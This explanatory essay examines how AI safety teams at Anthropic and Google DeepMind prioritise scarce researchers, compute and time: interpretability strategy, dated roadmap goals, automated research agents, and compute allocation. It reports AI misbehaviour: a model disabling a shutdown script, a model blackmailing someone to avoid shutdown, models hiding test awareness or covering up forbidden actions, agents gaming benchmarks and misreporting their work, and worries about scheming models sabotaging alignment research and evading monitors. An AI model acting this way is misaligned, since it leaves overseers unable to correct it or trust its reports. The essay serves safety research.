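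Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In one of the team's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt clearly stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Starting with weeks of work on the model's internal activity would have wasted most of that time.

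The team now starts with the methods that need the fewest resources and aims to learn within two weeks whether an idea is promising. If researchers want longer, they should set another limit and extend it only once. They also have to watch for a proxy task that rewards the wrong thing. For example, a lie detector that only flags a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on an easy test and miss every lie from a model careful enough not to write that.

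To choose projects, Nanda starts with everything that might help AGI go well. The team then keeps the projects that seem necessary, that suit interpretability researchers better than other people, and that it can test on current models. These researchers know how to manipulate a model's activations and have practice finding out why a model did something strange. Suppose one of them needs six weeks to build a filter or two weeks to explain an incident, while an engineer needs two weeks for the filter and nine for the incident. The researcher should work on incidents unless one filter is worth more than three explanations. This method ranks projects by value per week of scarce time, although the team doesn't publish numbers.

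### Anthropic's team follows a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team kept the older aim for longer. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for help with current models had grown.

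Part of that need comes from models doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read only what a model writes will miss more as this continues, so the team wants monitors that inspect activations.

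The team also has more incidents to investigate. Claude models broke into real computer systems during the cybersecurity tests described earlier, and AI systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know whether a model realised that its target was real, and they may not be able to tell from its answers. Nanda had suggested almost the same kind of investigation a year earlier, giving the example of a model that puts a security hole in important monitoring code. In that case, the lab would need to show whether the model was confused or hostile before anyone would respond properly.

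At the same time, tools that turn activations into text have become useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. "The user seems to be a nurse" would help the second copy more than "a medical question", so descriptions tend to become more informative with training.

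In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method is structured like a sparse autoencoder, but with a paragraph in the middle instead of a list of features. A paragraph is much easier to read, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. It may also be wrong, because training rewards a good reconstruction without directly testing whether the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

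The team kept some long-term work, mainly basic research on how models think and how training on one thing changes their behaviour elsewhere. It also continued to study features. In May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported an experiment with ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when researchers suppressed it. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

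Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it saw the usual evidence, which is the texts that most strongly activate each feature. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one affected, and to 0.355 when it was also given a clue about the words each feature promotes. The same method helped researchers find a "desperation" feature that could make another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, blackmail someone to avoid shutdown. The experiment with Opus is small, but it suggests that researchers can know what a feature responds to and still have little idea what it does.

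Newcomers do some of this work. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new kind of sparse autoencoder from the company's fellowship programme. In the October issue, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described another fellowship project, which improved a tool for reading the concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning. Giving methods research to fellows is a sensible way to continue it when experienced staff are busy with incidents, though those staff still need to spend some time on each fellow.

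### Goals with dates on them

Publishing goals in advance makes it harder for teams to describe a change of priorities however they like afterwards. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which began in February 2026, sets dated goals and logs every change to them. The table uses this log and *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old versions.

| Goal | First target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
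| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | finished 29 March; no new dated goal followed |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | two under way by 2 April |
| Plan a small research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | moved to 30 September, then broadly met |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | met by 8 July |
| Prototype a check that outputs come from the right model | 30 September 2026 | met |
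| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | partly met, then retired |
| Automate the search for ways past safeguards | 1 January 2027 | met 6 October 2026 |

The clearest example of triage is the extreme-security project, which Anthropic postponed on 5 May, ten days before the deadline, because it expected a long list of ordinary security improvements to do more good with the same resources. It also doubted that isolated computer networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes to test how much such a network would slow people down, but had done little on physical security "in favor of other work".

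Anthropic's constitution goal ended for several reasons. The company had planned to check a sample of its training data against the constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic reasonably stopped running them routinely. It also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended, but the reason there seems to have been a shortage of time. When it set the goal, Anthropic had warned that interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the time before release.

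Red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, went better than planned. Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for ways past the filters that stop people using its models to make biological weapons. It then gave an automated system the same eight questions to try against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks to months.

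This is a strong result, and Anthropic had rated its chances of meeting the goal as only moderate. But Anthropic also judged whether it had succeeded, and the goal arose from concern about well-funded attackers working for governments, who may be more skilled than contest entrants.

Five goals with target dates remained after the October update. They cover security, automatic investigation of attacks, monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development, and two policy proposals. None is an alignment goal, although alignment is one of the roadmap's four main areas. The company says it is reflecting on which alignment goals would be most effective. It still promises to keep the public constitution up to date.

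A list of dated goals will tend to favour projects with known steps to completion, such as security hardening, because target dates work best for them. Alignment research continues even without a target date.

Anthropic also thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. The deadline for its main security goal is 1 July 2027. If the early estimate is right, Anthropic could meet that deadline and still achieve the goal months after its models can do this work.

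*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy behind the roadmap, describes the roadmap as mostly very high level and finds nothing in it that seems likely to force the company to do much it wouldn't have done anyway. The second criticism is probably true of most of the goals, and Anthropic allows itself to change them. It says only that it will try not to weaken them on the grounds that it "simply can't execute". Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the company couldn't meet a goal or chose to do something else first. Still, Anthropic has published one postponement and one retired goal in the log, with reasons, and few companies volunteer that information.

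Shah and Farquhar's July 2026 summary describes Google DeepMind's alignment team putting more effort into getting methods into production, a shift in the same direction as the change in interpretability. OpenAI ended its largest long-term programme when it disbanded the Superalignment team, after the departures and compute shortage described earlier. More recently, it has shown interest in the kind of work others have cut. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI is in talks to buy or work with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata, a researcher there who argues that full understanding is more feasible than most people think.

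### Would a richer team have made the same changes?

A team with unlimited people and time would drop only worthless projects, so scarcity explains why teams cut useful work, but it doesn't explain which project they cut. Suppose work on sparse autoencoders yields 2 points of risk reduction per senior-month and the team's next best project yields 1.5. The team will switch if poor results lower the first figure to 1, or if a new project would yield 3, even if its staff and deadline stay the same.

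Poor results and new opportunities seem to explain most of Google DeepMind's change. The team would have got the same disappointing results with twice as many researchers. Older models showed little awareness of being tested, so the team couldn't have practised suppressing it on them. The team does give extra weight to AGI arriving within two to five years, but it wants measurable progress even if AGI is 20 years away, because it thinks research with regular feedback moves faster. Its account is fairly credible because the team admits making significant tactical errors in 2024, when a team looking for an excuse would more likely have blamed a lack of compute.

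Shortage of time probably mattered more at Anthropic. Its interpretability team couldn't control when incidents happened or when models began to reason less openly. With additional experienced researchers, it could have investigated the incidents and kept a larger group on full reverse-engineering. Even though the company was moving more than 100 people to safety work when Lindsey's update appeared, the team gave priority to work that would be useful soon. That fits the earlier evidence that engineers from other teams can't quickly replace senior researchers. But the difficulty of the original aim also contributed to the shift, so more staff might only have slowed it.

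### The case for ambitious work

Neither team says full reverse-engineering should stop everywhere. Google DeepMind calls it one bet among several and claims only that an additional interpretability researcher will probably do more good on problems with measurable results. Nanda is more pessimistic, and told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision is probably dead. Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors that show no sign of disappearing. Models also partly compensate when researchers disable a component, which hides what that component did. An AI agent that takes hundreds of steps is much harder to trace than a model answering one question.

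In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic named Richard objected to its whole approach to choosing research. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and probably would not have found them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Richard thinks much of AI safety has settled for small improvements, and that "everyone sure seems to have given up" on understanding intelligence itself. In his view, the theorists who once attempted this, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have mostly given up too, though they at least understood what they were giving up.

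Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, which could greatly reduce the risk from AI without anyone solving alignment. The real disagreement is about whether that is true. If it is, the labs' choice is clearly right. But if misaligned AI will defeat any safeguard built without a deep theory, a lab that improves its monitors every month is mostly wasting its time. Newton is also a slightly unfair example, because he had no deadline and because we remember the curious people whose curiosity paid off.

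Another participant worried about encouraging curiosity, since curiosity about intelligence had largely produced dangerous AI. Richard answered that modern AI advanced when researchers stopped trying to understand thinking and started chasing better scores. He admitted that this answer is easy to construct after the fact.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pragmatic teams judge interpretability projects against simpler methods that only read a model's answers, even though looking inside the model takes extra work. Projects that lose this comparison are dropped, even if they would have taught researchers more. The essay also harshly criticises tools that turn activations into text, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which statement, and the tools can report thoughts the model never had.

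Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. For example, one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model, and another group tries to discover it. A method that does best only on such tasks would still count as a success. The team also lets researchers follow their curiosity within a time limit.

Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic has been looser about this. One of its projects began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" in a chatbot is, and ran for a month or two without a clear goal before the researchers found a pattern of activity they could test. Nanda and colleagues think this works partly because the group has excellent judgement and is among the first to see new models, advantages that a student with an old open-weight model lacks.

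The strongest new evidence for the ambitious side came in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early examples. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model many early researchers studied, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% were. Results for language models look promising too. Cammarata counts a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative outputs separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, about 90% of these had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied.

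If this is right, Google DeepMind's negative results are evidence against sparse autoencoders but much weaker evidence against reverse-engineering, because researchers could study the neurons directly. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Goodfire also sells interpretability, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

Knowing what each neuron does is also far from understanding a model. If people understand 97% of neurons and a decision depends on 100 random ones, the chance that they understand all 100 is about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They may not need all 100 to spot a lie, but they would need most of them to prove that there isn't one. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the labs knows whether the results hold for models with secret designs. The original purpose was also to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations,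 where a label based on ordinary text may be wrong.

Whether more people should return to the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering depends partly on how many have left it. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people worked on it in 2025, while the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put pragmatic interpretability at 30 to 60. The midpoints are 150 and 45. If the two areas were equally valuable and one more person's contribution is, as before, inversely proportional to the number already there, an extra researcher added 3.3 times as much to pragmatic work as to reverse-engineering. If 80 people have since moved from reverse-engineering to pragmatic work, the numbers are 70 and 125, and an extra researcher now adds 1.8 times as much to reverse-engineering as to pragmatic work.

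Nobody has counted how many groups have actually changed direction. But the argument that persuaded two large labs to do so gets weaker as more groups join them, and a university group with no incidents to investigate has the least reason to follow.

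## Can AI systems do the work of scarce safety researchers?

Training a senior researcher takes years, but a lab with spare chips can start a hundred AI agents in an afternoon. If the agents do work that people would otherwise have done, the lab has used compute in place of researchers' time. About 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute already went to AI-driven work in July 2026.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour. They paid human researchers $150 an hour, so one human hour costs as much as about 37 agent-hours. Whether it is worth using agents instead depends on how much of the work they can do and how much human time it takes to check them.

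### Which steps of a project agents can do

A research project can be divided into six steps: choosing a question, designing experiments that could answer it, writing the code, running it, judging what the results mean and writing them up. Epoch AI divides AI R&D much more finely, into over sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, but six steps are enough to see where agents fail.

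*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the whole sequence. The team gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and separate credit for chips.

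The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, except that people had to fix one bug in the agent software.

| Step | What the agents did well | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an approach | thorough literature reviews; first ideas similar to the authors' own | gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours |
| Designing experiments | many checks of whether a result held up | small, hand-picked or artificial datasets that couldn't settle the question |
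| Coding | wrote and debugged nearly everything, including a fix for rented servers that kept crashing | very little |
| Running | hundreds of experiments | left more than half of the $3,000 unspent |
| Judging | caught an error in their own statistics | answered criticism with caveats instead of a new approach |
| Writing up | supplied code to reproduce every result | dense prose, over the page limit |

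Even the study's coauthors had underestimated how well the agents could code. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The bigger problem was that the agents gave up on ideas too easily. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that type would work.

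The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, the model failed in almost the same ways.

People gave the agents in this study their questions, so the study can't show how well agents choose questions themselves. The nearest evidence is an Anthropic test that saanyaojha describes in *The Capitalist's Conscience*. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone somewhat off course and asked models what they would do next. A judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's actual next step 51% of the time, and the later Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly and the judge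 was another Claude model.

Newer models are better, but the same steps still seem difficult. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models the kind of work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65%. Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the successors to those two models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

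### Reinventing a training method

A clear score doesn't guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose a recent human-invented training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen this method. Each got 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a method that beat a strong older one.

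On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain didn't come from the method. After allowing for both, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models made their work sound better than it was. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote in its transcript that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. By contrast, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped attractive claims when their experiments produced evidence against them. A supervisor can't know in advance which behaviour to expect,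 so they have to check everything.

Owen and Bye also tried models that had probably seen the human paper during training, and gave Fable 5 the paper's full text. None of these models matched the original result. The difficulty is therefore also in implementing ideas, not just coming up with them, since an agent can write code that runs and still fail to make a method work as well as its inventors did.

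### Trials on safety problems

Agents have done much better on some safety problems. In the April trial mentioned earlier, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

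(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap to that accuracy. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, at about $22 per agent-hour, including the compute for experiments.

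People still had to build the tests, and the agents kept finding ways to cheat on them. For example, an agent could find the correct answer to a question by changing its answer, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score rose. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, though they were supposed to learn this from the weak teacher. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. When the team tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspects it applied the idea badly, but a planner shouldn't yet assume that a method that scores 97% on small models will help a large one.

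The August trial by Chen and colleagues covered ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, another model checked the code for rule-breaking, and the agent then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. The agent received a score based on three to five public benchmarks and tried again.

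The best methods closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (exploiting loopholes in a task) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, at $4 an hour for each agent, plus the cost of the chips for training. One of the human researchers cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

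Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, each spent up to eight hours devising methods for the same tests. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could see their scores and make around 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea. In the April trial, though, giving each agent a different broad direction had helped a lot, because without one they all converged on a few ideas. It is still unclear how much guidance agents need from people.

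Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its solution used about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because Sonnet 5 worked directly on the audit score, while production training must also address many other problems. Another version of the paper has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the result better.

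### More agents can mean a longer queue

Suppose a senior researcher can check five results a week and each agent produces two a week. The researcher can check everything from two agents, but with ten agents, the backlog grows by 15 results a week. After ten weeks it reaches 150 results, which would take 30 weeks to check.

Now suppose one result in twenty is valuable. If the researcher can't tell which, more agents make no difference to how many valuable results they find. An automatic score lets them check the best results first, but only if bad results don't also score well:

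| Agents | Automatic score | Results per week | Valuable results found per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | none | 200 | 0.25 |
| 100 | gives top marks to valuable results and a tenth of the others | 200 | 1.7 |
| 100 | gives top marks only to valuable results | 200 | 5 |

In the third row, 10 valuable results and 19 worthless ones get top scores, so only about a third of the results the researcher checks are valuable. A fairly small flaw in the score removes two-thirds of the benefit.

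Checking usually takes less time than doing the work. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, grading took days, while the original research had taken months. If checking takes a fraction f of the time a person would need to do the work, agents can make that person at most 1/f times as productive. If checking a three-month project takes three days, the limit is about 20, however many agents the lab runs.

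AI reviewers might raise this limit. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents reviewed their own drafts over fifteen rounds, rejected every one, and found many of the flaws that the human graders found. But both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the agents would have accepted a good one. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

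### Which safety problems have trustworthy scores

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear success criteria, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. Their concern is with tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

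The ratings below are rough judgements:

| Safety problem | Possible score | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a strong model with a weak supervisor | accuracy on questions with known answers | high, if agents can't get at the answers |
| Blocking known attacks | share of attacks that get through | high for those attacks, lower for new ones |
| Catching sabotage by AI agents | share of deliberately planted sabotage caught | fair, since real sabotage may look different |
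| Finding a model's hidden goals | share of deliberately planted goals found | fair, for the same reason |
| Reducing deception or flattery | benchmarks and simulated conversations | limited, since the model may recognise a test |
| Deciding whether a new model is scheming | none that works reliably | very low |
| Deciding whether all the evidence makes a model safe to use | none | people have to judge |

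The scores near the top are reliable because someone knows the right answer, but agents may still find a shortcut. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, though some agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a banned plan. Only one of the cheating attempts reached the top three for its problem. These agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the rate may not stay this low.

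### What a team should do differently

In the example with five projects, the team needed one more senior-month and five more units of compute to do all four short projects. If agents halve the senior time that each of these projects needs, all four take only 6.5 of the team's 12 senior-months. But the team still lacks the compute, so the best plan is still worth 30 points. Five more units of compute would now add 6 points without any more senior time. In practice the team would need more than five, because agents use compute too.

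AI labour can therefore make compute the binding constraint. The team in the example has at least half of its senior time to spare, and should spend it where agents help least. This could mean designing better tests, investigating strange results or working on theory that needs little compute. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, so agents can't yet take over that job.

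Value per senior-month can mislead a planner here. If agents cut the senior time for a new filter from four weeks to one, the filter looks four times as good by that measure, and a team that follows the ranking may fill its whole plan with filters, even though the fifth adds much less than the first. The team should let agents try many measurable ideas and reserve some senior time for questions that have no score.

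Automating research also affects whom to hire. David Africa, who graded one of the two papers for Kirgis and colleagues, recommends people who can build tools for automated research or are very good at directing Claude, and perhaps experienced managers. This makes sense for measurable work. For other work, the team still needs people who can tell when an experiment was too small to prove anything, and they usually learn this by running experiments themselves. If agents take over the work juniors learn from, the shortage of senior researchers could get worse in a few years.

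### Can a lab trust models to do alignment research?

A lab does alignment research because it doesn't know whether it can trust its models, so handing the research to those models looks circular. A scheming model could design tests that its successor will pass, or falsely report that a promising method had failed. Yet all the lab plans for short timelines discussed earlier rely on AI for much of this work.

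Supporters of delegation can reply that a lab doesn't have to trust every model equally. It can start with a model that it has good evidence isn't scheming, use that model to help check a slightly stronger one, and continue in small steps. It can also guard against sabotage by keeping test answers where the agents can't reach them and having other models read the agents' code, as Chen and colleagues did in their trial. They add that their kind of work is comparatively safe to delegate because fixes are tested on a benchmark, so a persuasive but wrong argument won't help an agent.

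These precautions work best against today's models, which still tend to reveal their cheating in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring. Their trial also provides little evidence about large capability gaps between models, because Sonnet 5 scored only two points below the early Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 versus 158).

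Bowkis and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, argue that delegating safety research to AI could fail even if no model is scheming. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people miss. Agents will also make mistakes that no human would. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Current models also misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases.

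The agents could also make the same errors across many studies, because they share weights and training data. Suppose ten studies suggest a new model is safe, but all ten depend on the same wrong assumption about how models think. The lab then has much less evidence than it believes. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the mistake, but in alignment the lab might find out only after a misaligned model was in use.

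Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make shared mistakes too. For example, physicists believed for decades that an invisible medium carried light. A lab should therefore compare AI research with what its few senior people could do in the same time, and imperfect help may be better than leaving most of the work undone. But a large volume of AI research also presses those people to check it quickly, which makes them miss more mistakes.

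Bowkis and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless. Among other things, they suggest that one team hide errors in a collection of research papers and count how many a second team finds with AI help. If the second team finds 60 out of 100, the lab has a rough idea of how much to trust its reviews. Another approach is to break a difficult judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it. But people still have to make some of the smaller judgements, and current methods can't combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason.

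The objection is convincing when agents decide whether a model is safe, but much less so when they improve a filter, because people can test the filter by attacking it.

### Does AI labour help capability research more?

AI systems probably do work that scarce safety researchers would otherwise do, but the evidence is indirect. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for safety research.

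The main reason to expect a difference is that capability researchers get more direct feedback. They can change how a model learns and run a benchmark to see whether it has improved, but safety researchers can't give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would. Safety experiments may also become slower. Chen and colleagues' agents could test a fix after half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability as a result.

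The experiments don't show this difference. Agents achieved 15% of the human gain on Owen and Bye's capability problem and closed 97% of the gap on Wen and colleagues' safety problem. But the two percentages measure different things, and the capability problem may have been harder. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed on both questions, although the one about personas is much more relevant to safety than the one about tables.

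This suggests that agents help with work that has a good score, whatever its purpose. Suppose they make such work ten times as fast and don't help with anything else. If it takes up 80% of the time in capability research and 40% in safety research, the overall speed-ups are

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6 for capability research

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.6 for safety research

The shares are invented, and a real team would have to measure its own. It could pair similar projects, randomly give agents to one project in each pair, and record the senior staff hours each project takes, including time spent checking. Asking staff how much faster they feel isn't enough, as METR warned about Anthropic's survey.

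## Which limits could be loosened, and at what cost?

Executives could change a safety team's compute and deadlines within weeks, and a government could order them to. The objection that triage helps keep bad limits in place is therefore stronger for compute and time than for the supply of senior researchers. But extra chips have to be taken from someone else's work, and a later deadline has drawbacks too.

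### Who gives up the chips

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from serving customers or from capability research. Gan imagines a lab that initially uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from doing a programmer's job to outperforming top experts, while the lab's total compute doubles every six months.

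Capability, F, rises at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the lab's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with help from a model of capability F. The elasticity ε measures how strongly the pace of research depends on compute. Gan sets ε to one half, so halving x multiplies the pace by √½, or about 0.71, which is a slowdown of about 29%.

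If the lab halves the share for the whole period, it finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if total compute stayed the same, but the lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same labour and half the compute, the pace falls to 73% of its original level, close to Gan's figure.

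Taking chips from customers reduces their service now, but better models still arrive on schedule. Taking them from capability research preserves current service, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be released when that research finishes. However, slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, so at the allocation where Gan compares the two sources, a chip from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than a chip from customers.

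Whether it is better to take chips from customers or from capability research depends on how many chips customers can use when capability research finishes and releases them. If customers can use all of them at once, their share rises to 95%, so a late finish deprives them of a lot of service. In that case, taking chips from customers reduces the danger about a third more for the same loss of service. If customers can't use any of the released chips, they lose little service from a delay, and taking chips from capability research is better by about a third. The two options are equally good when the customer share after the finish is 63.5%.

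The cheaper source of extra safety compute also depends on the starting shares. It is capability research if that has more than 64% of all compute, and customers if capability research has less than 42%, however much compute customers could use later. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on R&D in 2025, so its cheaper source would depend on how much customers could use later. Anthropic's stock market filing, which Gan cites, shows that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more includes free users and staff use as well as research, but it suggests that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research.

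Gan also has to assume how much customers value additional compute. In the main version, four times the compute gives them twice the value. If value rises much more slowly, capability research should always give up the compute, and if it rises much faster, customers should. Nobody has good long-run estimates of this, so the calculation is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for settling it.

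### Why safety spending should come early

Gan compares several ways to use a fixed cut in service to customers, equal to about two months of their average service during the 18 months. Capability research keeps its 50% in all of them.

| Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the capability gain, then 5% | 52% |
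| more than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

The last three rows take the same amount of compute from customers. Using it early does better because a safety method discovered in the second month helps for the remaining 16, while one discovered in the seventeenth hardly helps. Customers also lose less by giving up chips early, when the models they can run on them are weaker.

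Part of this advantage comes from a doubtful assumption. In Gan's model, the rate of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. A 5% share contains eight times as many chips at the end of the 18 months as at the start, yet the lab learns no more from it per month. If learning grew with the square root of the number of chips instead, the growth of compute would no longer be a reason to spend early, but an early discovery would still protect more of the period.

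The probabilities are calculated from assumed risks and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also adopts the example's judgement that a much more cautious approach would reduce the risk to 40%, and treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. He then works out how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. The fall from 75% to 51% follows from those choices. If the starting risk is 25%, and the pause is assumed to reduce it in the same proportion, the risk falls to 14%. If the starting risk is 10%, it falls to about 5%.

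Gan's model also leaves out researchers. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to more than a third would immediately give a safety team about seven times as many chips, but the same senior people would have to decide what to run on them. Gan does include diminishing returns, by assuming that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Seven times the chips therefore produce only 1.8 times the learning. A team short of senior researchers might gain much less.

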